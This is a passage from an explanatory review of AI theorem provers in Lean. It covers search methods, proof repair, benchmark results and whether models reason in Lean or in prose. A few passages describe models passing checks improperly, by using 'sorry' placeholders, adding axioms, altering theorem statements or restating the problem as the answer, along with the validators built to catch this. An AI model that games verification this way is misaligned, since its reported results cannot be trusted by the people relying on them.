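The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success. A model with an average success rate of 1% might instead prove one theorem in a hundred every time and the other 99 never, in which case a hundred attempts at each would still prove only one theorem. Real models fall between these extremes. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@*k*, the share of theorems proved in at least one of *k* attempts. More attempts helped with the easier theorems, but the model hardly ever proved the most difficult ones. Repeated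 attempts help only once training or feedback has raised the chance of success above zero.

A sound kernel is also not enough to make the training loop sound. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, that lets an unfinished file compile with a warning. A proof's author can also add an axiom or change the theorem without disclosing it. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate validator to compare the final proof with the original statement and reject placeholders and added assumptions. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every proof as ordinary Lean code and verified it again. Such gaps matter more in training than in human use, because training rewards any proof that passes the checks, even an invalid one.

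### Searching tactic by tactic

Models produce proofs in two main ways. One is to search through goal states, as a chess program searches through positions. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof does this, and NanoProof closely follows its design.

In this kind of search, the model is both an *actor*, which proposes tactics for a goal state, and a *critic*, which estimates how many more steps the proof needs from that state. A search program keeps a tree of the states reached so far. In each round, it follows the most promising branches to an unexplored state, gets tactics from the actor and runs each one in Lean. It discards the tactics that Lean rejects, adds the states that the others lead to, and passes the critic's estimates for those states back up the tree to guide the next round.

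In the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, after the two `obtain` lines have produced `k` and `m`, the actor might propose `exists k + m`, `exists k + k` and `exists k + n`. Lean immediately rejects the last because there is no `n`, and accepts the other two. If the critic rates the state after `exists k + m` as one step from the end, the search continues from that state and `omega` finishes the proof. If the search tries `exists k + k` first, `omega` fails, and the search goes back to `exists k + m` without redoing the earlier steps.

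Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, produces a base case and an inductive step. When a search program tries several tactics on the same goal, only one has to succeed. The program records both kinds of branching in an AND-OR tree, so it can work on the base case and the inductive step separately and give more time to the harder one. NanoProof's reward is −*d*, where *d* is the depth of the finished proof tree, so a shallow proof with many branches scores better than a long chain.

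Much of the search is wasted. In one typical run, 18% of the otherwise valid tactics only led back to a goal already on the same path. At 32% of the states, the actor proposed the same tactic more than once, leaving fewer distinct tactics to try. Even successful proofs contained detours, and a clean-up program shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic.

With 16 attempts per problem, NanoProof proved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. Kripner and Straka estimate that it used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, though AlphaProof solved nearly all of miniF2F. NanoProof's result shows that a small model, trained from scratch by two university researchers, can learn to write valid Lean for problems of this kind.

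### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. To get enough statements to practise on, the company trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, then ran it on about a million problems. According to Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's regional press service, AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem if both figures describe the same collection. AlphaProof then spent weeks proving or disproving statements, and every proof that Lean accepted went back into its training.

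AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean, so the contest did not test autoformalization. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

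Some of the work took place outside Lean. Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for instance "find all pairs", and a Lean theorem must include the answer before anyone can prove it. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Wieser (2025) started, a participant quotes the *Nature* paper on how the team found these answers. The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, to suggest hundreds of candidates with the help of Python programs. The candidates included the right answer each time, which AlphaProof then had to prove.

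During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on the problems it could not solve directly. It generated variants of each problem and ran the usual training loop on them until it found a full solution to the original. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reports that it generated millions of variants. This can help because there is nothing to reward if every attempt at the original fails, while an easier variant, such as a special case or a version with an extra assumption, may yield a few accepted proofs. The model learns from these proofs and specializes in that one problem.

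Google DeepMind's two systems together solved one contest problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others. The human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Dong-A Ilbo that the formal method is slow because AlphaProof has to prove everything in code. A mathematician can cite a known theorem, but if the theorem is missing from Lean's library, AlphaProof has to prove it from scratch. Oum expects such systems to speed up as the library grows.

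The olympiad result showed that a model could write original Lean proofs of very hard problems, but it was less clear how reliably it could do so. Requena and colleagues report that AlphaProof scored 56% on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Nature Asia also reports that AlphaProof's developers found it had limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

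### Whole proofs and repair

The other way is to have the model write the whole proof as one text, which Lean checks at the end. This is harder in one respect, because the model doesn't see the goal states along the way. Once it has written `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha`, it has to work out that `hk` is the hypothesis `a = 2 * k`. But it is more convenient, because any language model can write a text, whereas tree search needs specially prepared data, a critic and a close connection to Lean. Whole-proof generation therefore gained from every general improvement in language models, and it overtook tree search on the main benchmarks.

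Recent general-purpose models still rarely succeeded on the first try. Requena and colleagues tested several models from Anthropic and Google on 100 PutnamBench problems, without tools or feedback. Each model proved only around 5% of the problems within 20 attempts.

Results improved greatly when models received feedback on their mistakes. Requena and colleagues built a simple agent, AxProverBase, in which a language model proposes a proof, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go back to the model for another try. If the model had chosen `exists k + k` in the even-number proof, Lean would report that `omega` could not prove the equation, and the model could trace the error to the witness. A fresh attempt would not use this information. Of everything Requena and colleagues added to the bare model, this feedback improved results the most.

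The model tended to repeat older mistakes when it could see only its latest attempt. Requena and colleagues tried showing it the last five attempts or letting it keep notes. Both helped, but the notes worked better, with 7% more theorems proved at a 20% lower total cost. Search tools for Mathlib and the web gave a further, smaller gain. A second language model checks each proof that compiles, in case the first has changed the theorem or used a trick that the automatic checks missed.

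The largest group of errors came from Mathlib, where models misremembered the names of theorems and tactics or misused them. Google's models also tended to write for older versions of Lean. Errors in imports, the lines at the top of a file that load parts of the library, made up 56% of the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those of Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 1.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models.

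Changes between Lean versions can break people's proofs too. In the AlphaProof thread, one participant pasted a proof from the *Nature* paper into a newer version of Lean and got an error because the tactic `field_simp` had changed. The rules of a designed code are fixed in advance, but a new version can change them. Part of what a model learned in training therefore goes out of date, and the model needs some way to look up the current vocabulary.

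### Credit for single steps

GRPO, as described above, scores a proof as a whole. If nine tactics are fine and the tenth fails, all ten become less likely. Kim and Yun tried to use more of Lean's feedback, which also shows which tactics ran without an error.

Kim and Yun's rule finds the first tactic with an error in a rejected proof. Tactics before it get one fixed score, *d*<sub>1</sub>, and that tactic and all later ones get another, *d*<sub>2</sub>. Later tactics count as failed even if Lean reports no errors in them, because they continue a proof that has already gone wrong. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets a score of 1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average result from each tactic's score and add the difference to the ordinary advantage, but only at the tactic's first token.

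The gains were small. They trained two models with seven billion adjustable numbers each and compared them with the same models before this training:

| Model and benchmark | 32 attempts, before → after | 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 55.9% → 57.1% | 56.7% → 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 17.2% → 18.6% | 19.1% → 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, miniF2F | 54.9% → 56.3% | 57.2% → 57.8% |
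| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 + STP, ProofNet | 16.8% → 17.6% | 17.7% → 18.5% |

ProofNet consists of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself, not from the credit for single steps. However, Kim and Yun report that their method beat training on whole-proof results alone in most but not all settings.

The even-number proof suggests one reason why the method doesn't help more. The wrong choice `exists k + k` causes an error only one line later, at `omega`, so Kim and Yun's rule would score the wrong choice as a sound step and `omega` as the failure. Lean can check only whether a step is allowed, so the critic in a tree search has to learn to judge whether the step leads toward a proof.

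### A model built for Lean

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) presents a model that the French company trained specifically for Lean and released for free that July. The model has 119 billion parameters but uses only six billion for each token, so it takes relatively little computation to run.

Leanstral learned to repair proofs in two training environments. In the first, it receives a theorem to prove or disprove, submits an attempt, and uses Lean's messages to try again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the second, it edits files, runs commands and inspects goal states to complete tasks such as filling the gaps in a partly finished project or proving auxiliary lemmas. When the record of its work gets too long, a summary replaces it and the model continues from there.

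Leanstral solved all of miniF2F and 587 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem, and estimates $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5, an earlier system that solved seven fewer problems. Leanstral's PutnamBench score depends heavily on how much it may write. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million and 587 with four million. At the four-million-token limit, most of the text went into proofs that Lean had rejected at least once.

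Mistral AI tested Leanstral on contributions to the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The model scored 28.9 with one attempt per task and 43.2 with eight, the latter ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 39.6. A model can therefore get a perfect score on olympiad problems and still fail at more than half of the everyday work in a large Lean project, where its proofs must fit definitions that other people have written.

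### General-purpose models in simple loops

A few years ago, general-purpose language models wrote Lean so badly that developers had to train specialized ones. Requena and colleagues found that this was no longer necessary. Their system, AxProverBase, used Claude Opus 4.5 without further training and solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run. Hilbert, a much more elaborate system, solved 55.9% but used 1.88 billion tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized prover from 2025, had solved 7.1% with 1,024 attempts per problem.

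Even a general-purpose model must have seen a good deal of Lean code in training to write a valid line of it, and its developer may also have used Lean in reinforcement learning. The result shows that writing Lean can be one skill among many in a model that also writes English and Python.

Moalla and colleagues at Meta took the idea further with h1, a program that lets a model edit a Lean file, compiles every edit immediately and returns the errors and open goals. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof. When the validator rejects a submission, the model gets a summary of what has worked so far and continues. h1 includes no instructions for planning a proof or dividing it into lemmas. Successful runs took as long as 95 hours in one case and 1,123 rounds of summary in another.

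Many recent provers surround a language model with a human-designed workflow in which one agent plans the proof, others prove the lemmas and another puts the pieces together. Moalla and colleagues kept h1 simple to test whether the "bitter lesson" applies to such workflows. This is computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which plans a proof as a network of lemmas, running both on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a single long run per problem, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 in four runs at about $1.47 each, with the help of proofs in ordinary language.

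People designed both the workflow and Lean, but only the workflow lost its advantage here. Both systems used Lean, and how a model gets access to it mattered a great deal. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase, but in h1 it did better at the same budget. A score for "writing Lean" always measures a model together with its tools, and part of Gemini's apparent weakness in Lean was a weakness of the program around it.

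### Scores in late 2026

The main benchmarks range from school competitions to research:

| Benchmark | Contents | AxProverBase | Leanstral 1.5 | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 olympiad and undergraduate problems | – | 100% | – |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from the Putnam competition | 54.7% | 87.4% | 99.7% |
| FATE-H | 100 graduate-level algebra problems | 66% | 87% | – |
| FATE-X | 100 algebra problems at the level of PhD exams or beyond | 24% | 34% | 90% |
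| LeanCat | Problems in category theory, a very abstract field | 59% | – | – |
| FormalQualBench | 23 theorems at the level of PhD exams | – | – | 61% |
| FC100-solved | 100 research conjectures with known solutions | – | – | 78% |

The columns are not directly comparable. AxProverBase used Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 50 rounds of repair, Leanstral had eight attempts on PutnamBench, and h1 had one very long run with newer models, GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench and GPT-5.6 Sol on the others. Still, progress has clearly been fast. On FATE-X, the specialized open provers that Requena and colleagues list for comparison solved nothing in 64 attempts.

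PutnamBench scores no longer separate the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four that had reported solving all 672 problems by September 2026, in the version of the benchmark that supplies the final answers. One of them is Aleph Prover. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), its proofs average 924 lines, and finding one took an average of about six hours, $74 and 2,538 calls to Lean. One problem took 37,061 calls. Aleph Prover also corrected the formal statements of 28 problems that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 changes. Moalla and colleagues solved 670 problems, which they regard as all that could be solved as written, so when a system this strong misses a problem, the formal statement may be wrong.

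The Putnam problems have another weakness as a test, because solutions to most of them have been public for years. A model may have read these solutions in training, and even one in English contains the idea for a Lean proof. New competitions avoid this. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the contest in December 2025 and the other four in the following days. Its proof of the first problem took 110 minutes and was 652 lines long. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad from statements that Axiom Math had formalized. Two years earlier, Google DeepMind solved four of the six olympiad problems using two systems, with up to three days per problem and a translation by hand.

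Harder tests are replacing the old ones. Lean's benchmark, lean-eval, tests provers on difficult theorems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. Mathematicians have already proved most of these theorems. In early September 2026, Axiom Math's prover led the Lean leaderboard with 264 solved problems.

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of unproved statements in Lean, and it settled eight of them. One concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* such that every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to *N* in two colours gives some *k* evenly spaced numbers the same colour. h1 proved that *W*(*k*) grows faster than 2<sup>*k*</sup>, meaning that *W*(*k*)/2<sup>*k*</sup> tends to infinity. Successes like this one are good evidence that a model can write Lean well even without a known proof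 to follow. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that writes perfect Lean can still fail on a problem that nobody has solved in any language.

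## Whether models reason in Lean or only write results in it

A model that produces a correct Lean proof may have worked out the argument in English or in its internal activations, and used Lean only to record and check the result. In that case, the high scores on PutnamBench show that models can write in a designed code without showing that such a code is useful for reasoning.

A model computes with vectors whatever it writes, so in one sense its reasoning always happens outside Lean. Likewise, when a person does long division on paper, her brain carries out each step, but the paper holds digits she would otherwise lose. Lean plays the same role as the paper only if later steps use what the model has already written in Lean. If deleting all the Lean written before the final proof would not change that proof, the reasoning took place elsewhere.

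*Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning by language models, asks whether models track a proof's state internally or only imitate the writing of people who did. The question matters most for models that write a whole proof in one go, without seeing Lean's goal states.

### Four arrangements

Provers combine Lean with other codes in four main ways.

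- *Goal-state search.* The model reads a goal state and proposes a tactic, and Lean computes the next goal state. AlphaProof works this way, and the method needs no prose at all.
- *Interleaving.* The model writes a long text in which English sentences alternate with fragments of Lean, and then writes out the complete proof. An example is Kimina-Prover, which the research group Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2025.
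- *Outline filling.* The model writes a proof in prose and turns it into a Lean outline that states the main steps without proving them. The system then fills the gaps one by one. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, describe a prover of this kind.
- *Translation.* A complete prose proof exists before anyone writes any Lean. Gauss, an agent from the company Math, Inc., worked from existing mathematics in this way in 2025, when it formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem that mathematicians had proved more than a century earlier.

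An outline for the theorem about even numbers could look like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  have h : a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by sorry
  exact ⟨k + m, h⟩
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `sorry` marks its missing proof. Lean can already confirm that the theorem follows if the claim is true. A different model can then work on proving the claim, which is a smaller problem, without knowing the rest of the proof.

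### One model, with and without prose

The most direct comparison comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a prover with two modes. One prompt asks for Lean code straight away, and another asks the same model to reason in prose first. On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, the version with 671 billion parameters achieved these results:

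| Attempts per problem | Lean only | Prose, then Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |

An attempt with prose uses 6,752 tokens on average, compared with 762 for Lean alone. Even so, 32 attempts with prose (about 216,000 tokens per problem) solved more problems than 8,192 attempts without it (about 6.2 million). With a very small token budget, writing Lean directly probably works better. One attempt with prose uses as many tokens as about nine direct attempts, which would probably solve more than the 61.9% of problems that one attempt with prose solves, since 32 direct attempts solve 73.8%. Prose is therefore most useful on problems that the model hardly ever solves by writing Lean directly.

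The larger model also gained from prose on harder tests. With 1,024 attempts per problem, its score on the textbook exercises of ProofNet rose from 31.2% to 37.1%, and on PutnamBench it solved 49 problems instead of 16. A smaller version with seven billion parameters seemed to do worse with prose on PutnamBench, solving 11 problems with it and 23 without. That reversal is doubtful because, as Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a bug in Lean's front end, since fixed, had let some wrong proofs pass without being checked by the kernel. The miniF2F results are more reliable, because *ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs, covered 635 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the largest Kimina-Prover, and all of them passed the kernel's check.

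The benefit of prose has two other possible explanations. DeepSeek put the prose mode through an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which might account for the difference. A longer text also gives a model more computation, so the prose might help regardless of its content. Ren and colleagues noticed during training that the finished proofs often departed from the lemmas in the prose plan. They therefore gave the model an extra reward, early in training, for including every planned lemma, and report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. This counts against the second explanation, because if the prose helped only by adding computation, making the proof follow it should not have improved accuracy.

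The result partly supports the objection. For this model, Lean alone was a worse intermediate code than prose followed by Lean. But the prose did not have to contain the whole argument. In the examples that taught the model to plan, DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, wrote a prose analysis and a Lean outline, and a small prover filled the gaps in the outline. The plan was therefore written in Lean as a series of formal claims well before the proof was complete.

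### Plans in a search over goal states

Goal-state search can benefit from prose, even though it needs prose the least. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proves theorems in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. The agent writes a plan in ordinary language, then searches the library for lemmas whose descriptions fit the plan. It also reviews its riskier tactics after Rocq has accepted them. With the same number of calls to the language model, it proved about 23% more theorems than the best earlier agent.

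One example shows why it is not enough for the proof language to accept a step. The theorem concerns two lists stored end to end in a computer's memory, starting at some position. The model fixed the position and then started an induction on the length of the first list. Rocq accepted both steps. But when the proof removes the first item from the list, the remaining items start at a later position, and the induction hypothesis covers only lists that start at the original one. The hypothesis was therefore useless, but Rocq's response didn't indicate this. On review, the model identified the hypothesis as too weak and recorded the reason in prose. On the next attempt, it avoided the mistake and completed the proof.

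The comparison is between two whole systems, so the 23% includes the effects of any other differences between the agents, as well as those of planning and reviewing. Still, the example separates two jobs that a code can do in a search. The goal state records exactly where the proof stands, and the model used English to express its judgement that the proof was in a bad state.

### Strategies that fit the code

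Interleaving is harder to assess. Kimina-Prover's developers created training examples by giving a general-purpose model complete Lean proofs with matching prose proofs and having it write the thinking that might have led from one to the other. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 68.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem and 80.7% with 8,192. These scores are below those of DeepSeek's model with prose, but the models differ in size and training data as well as in format. To test interleaving, researchers would have to train the same model in both formats, or remove the Lean fragments from Kimina-Prover's thinking and measure how many fewer problems it solves.

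Its finished proofs do give some idea of how Lean affects a model's choice of strategy. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, print one about three consecutive positive whole numbers whose product is eight times their sum. The task is to show that their squares add up to 77. A person might call the numbers *a*, *a* + 1 and *a* + 2. Their sum is 3(*a* + 1), so the condition is

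*a*(*a* + 1)(*a* + 2) = 24(*a* + 1).

Dividing by *a* + 1 leaves *a*(*a* + 2) = 24, so *a* = 4, and 16 + 25 + 36 = 77. Instead of dividing, Kimina-Prover's proof shows that *a* is at most 6, uses the tactic `interval_cases` to go through the possible values, and uses `omega` to prove each case.

Trying all six values is a complete proof, although Liang and colleagues regard it as a lucky guess and as a sign that training had taught the model to rely on automatic tactics instead of insight. It is also sensible in Lean, where a single word sets up all the cases, though on paper the division is less work. This is modest evidence that Lean does more than record a proof found elsewhere, since the model used an approach that Lean makes easy.

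The habit works badly on problems with no short list of cases. One problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions *f* from the whole numbers to the whole numbers with

*f*(2*a*) + 2*f*(*b*) = *f*(*f*(*a* + *b*)) for all *a* and *b*.

In three sampled attempts, DeepSeek's largest prover substituted particular values into the equation, up to dozens at a time, and handed the results to automatic tactics. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed a series of lemmas. Setting *a* = 0 gives *f*(*f*(*b*)) = 2*f*(*b*) + *f*(0). Combining this with the original equation gives *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) − *f*(0), so the graph of *f* is a straight line, *f*(*x*) = *cx* + *f*(0). Substituting that into the original equation leaves only *c* = 0 and *c* = 2. DeepSeek's prover generated many valid equations but did not pick out the few that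 mattered. Three attempts at one problem are a small sample, but they illustrate this weakness in the provers of 2025.

### One model for ideas and another for proofs

Liang and colleagues concluded that different models should do the planning and the proving. In their system, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons about a theorem and writes only the Lean statements of lemmas that might help. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then makes up to 128 attempts to prove each lemma, and the system discards those it cannot prove. Finally, a model proves the theorem from the remaining lemmas. The system solved five of the non-geometry olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, a set on which Liang and colleagues knew of no earlier success by an open-source prover.

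Liang and colleagues had planned to use DeepSeek's prover for the final step too, but it tended to start from scratch without using the lemmas. General-purpose models were better at using them. In a further experiment, the team proved the most difficult lemmas by hand or assumed them, and the system then solved considerably more problems. Its plans were thus often good enough, but it lacked a prover able to carry them out.

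Hilbert has a similar division of labour but can divide a problem repeatedly:

1. A specialized prover tries the theorem directly, four times.
2. If it fails, a general-purpose model, the *reasoner*, writes a prose proof with the help of theorems retrieved from Mathlib and turns it into a Lean outline. Lean checks that the outline holds together.
3. The prover tries each gap four times.
4. For a gap that survives, the reasoner judges whether the claim is true and correctly stated. If not, it revises the outline. If so, it tries to write a short Lean proof itself.
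5. The system turns any gap that is still open into a new theorem with its own prose proof and outline.

Varambally and colleagues ran this procedure with different reasoners and provers on the miniF2F test problems:

| Reasoner | With Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | With DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion parameters, Lean only) |
|---|---|---|
| None, four attempts | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | – |
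| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |

On their own, the two provers' scores were 13 percentage points apart. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner, the difference was less than one point, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the weaker prover scored higher. The choice of reasoner still mattered. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that contributed most to Hilbert's success, solved only 49.1% of the problems when it had to write complete Lean proofs by itself, even with 16,384 attempts at each.

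This is the best evidence for the objection, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean were clearly separate skills. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks in the table. Hilbert uses far more computation than four direct attempts. The reasoner also writes the outlines and some short proofs in Lean, so a better reasoner may also have written better Lean.

A failed attempt to prove something in Lean can also change Hilbert's prose plan. A step can be true on paper but false in Lean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. When a claim turns out to be wrong, the system writes a new outline that takes the problem into account.

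The gap between solving problems in prose and proving them in Lean was partly temporary. In mid-2025, according to an evaluation that Varambally and colleagues cite, language models could solve about 83% of the PutnamBench problems in prose, as judged by people, while the best publicly available provers solved about 13% in Lean. Hilbert raised the Lean score to 70% by its developers' count, though Requena and colleagues list 55.9%. By September 2026, several systems had solved the entire benchmark in Lean, so the best systems no longer show this gap on Putnam problems.

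### Finding the answer before the proof

Many competition problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and most Lean benchmarks supply the answer in the formal statement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this "Easy Mode". In "Hard Mode", the statement has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. A variant of a 1962 olympiad problem, for instance, asks for all real numbers *x* with

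√(√(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1)) > 1/2.

The solutions run from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √127/32. The prover is given that upper bound in Easy Mode but has to find it in Hard Mode, and nobody would find √127 by trying plausible tactics.

In the system of Liu and colleagues, a general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-120B, solves the problem in ordinary language, then looks for errors in its solution and corrects them. It writes its answer into the formal statement, which turns a Hard Mode problem into an Easy Mode one. A prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, then tries to prove the statement in up to 32 attempts. The prover gets only the answer from the first model, so it has to find its own argument.

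To test the design, Liu and colleagues compared it with two simpler ones. In one, the prover had to fill both gaps itself. In the other, a language model had to find the answer and rewrite the statement in a single step, without a separate prose solution. The numbers of problems solved were:

| Benchmark | Prover fills both gaps | Answer and rewriting in one step | Prose solution first |
|---|---|---|---|
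| miniF2F-Hard (244 problems) | 57 | 38 | 201 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 23 | 19 | 36 |
| CombiBench (100) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| FIMO-Hard (149) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When Goedel-Prover-V2 was given the benchmark's correct answers, it solved 215 problems on miniF2F and 43 on PutnamBench, only slightly more than with answers found in prose. Prose was therefore a far better code for finding answers to competition problems of moderate difficulty. The two harder collections show no difference mainly because the prover could solve so few of their problems.

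Lack of training may explain part of the effect, since Liu and colleagues point out that provers have not been trained on statements with two gaps. They also found that models in the simpler designs sometimes filled the answer gap with a restatement of the problem. "The solutions are all *x* that satisfy the inequality" is true and easy to prove, but it is not an answer. Liu and colleagues excluded such proofs by hand. A training program for Hard Mode would need to exclude them automatically, which is difficult because the kernel accepts them.

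Liu and colleagues also note that their reasoning model gets more than 80% of PutnamBench answers right, while formal provers solve less than 10% of the problems. This comparison overstates the advantage of prose, because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong argument, whereas every step of a Lean proof has to be correct. The model may also have remembered some of the published answers.

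### Whether training on Lean weakened other reasoning

If Lean suited models badly, training them on it might damage their reasoning in prose. Liang and colleagues suspected exactly this. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model for mathematics in ordinary language, with a small Kimina-Prover that other developers had made from it. Both had to solve problems in prose:

| Test | Before Lean training | After Lean training |
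|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 attempt | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, 1 attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, 4 attempts | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

MATH is a large set of school competition problems, and AIME is a harder American competition. The prover did worse on every measure, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the widest gap there amounts to between three and four problems.

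Liang and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final proof. Their experiment can't establish this, because the small Kimina-Prover learned mainly by imitating the output of a larger one. It also can't establish that Lean is the cause, because additional training on any narrow task can weaken a model's other abilities. Asperti and colleagues cite research on such side effects that isn't specific to Lean. A fair test would give copies of one model the same amount of extra training, one in Lean, one in Python and one in mathematical prose, and then compare them on new problems in prose. Until someone does this, the result justifies little more than caution about small specialized provers.

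### Prose and Lean at the 2025 olympiad

In 2024, the AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad used formal methods. Liu and colleagues note that most had switched to ordinary language a year later. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems in prose, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both models kept to the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request.

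ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote its proofs in Lean and used a separate program for geometry. It completely solved four problems in three days and a fifth later. Harmonic's Aristotle also produced formal solutions to five problems. Grading these solutions needed less human judgement, because Lean checked the proofs and people only had to check that the formal statements matched the problems. All four systems failed on the sixth problem.

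The formal systems eventually solved as many problems as the prose systems, and Lean made their solutions easier to trust. But Seed-Prover took days to do what the prose systems did in hours. Working time is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a company can run more computers in parallel, but the difference fits the other results from 2025.

The strongest provers of 2026 no longer fit neatly into one of the four arrangements. Meta's h1, for example, can reason in prose, write an outline with gaps, or proceed tactic by tactic, and can switch approaches along the way. It solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, which shows how well this combination works but not how much each code contributed. Public scores do not show this either, because Lean's leaderboard counts solved theorems and links to any public proofs, and a finished proof does not record how the prover found it.

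### What models write when nobody asks for Lean

If a model used Lean when it was free to use something else, that would also be evidence that Lean suits it. Little evidence is available, and much of it concerns prose instead. Ren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's largest prover, when run in its Lean-only mode, often added short comments in ordinary language to its code. Lean ignores comments, so they could not directly help a proof pass, but they resemble brief reasoning steps. The smaller model, which wrote shorter proofs, did this less. The comments may still be a habit from training, since programmers and mathematicians also add comments to their code.

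Kimina-Prover shows the opposite tendency. Liang and colleagues report that it could still write good solutions in prose if they prompted it appropriately, which suggests that it was otherwise inclined to write Lean. Because a model's defaults reflect what its developers rewarded, this inclination is expected after so much training on Lean proofs and is not evidence that the model reasons better in Lean.

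The many calls to Lean in recent provers don't show that the models chose it freely either, because their task is to produce a Lean proof. A better test would give a general-purpose model ordinary mathematical problems and a working copy of Lean that it may use or ignore, and would grade only the final answer. Researchers could count how often the model uses Lean and on which problems, and remove Lean from half of the runs to see whether having it improves the answers. None of the experiments above does this, so whether models would choose Lean for their own reasoning is still unknown.

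### Feedback during the search

How much Lean contributes to the reasoning depends largely on when its feedback arrives. When a model writes many proofs independently and Lean picks out a correct one, the model has finished its reasoning before Lean checks anything. Translating a finished prose proof into Lean is usually similar, although it can expose a gap that someone must then repair.

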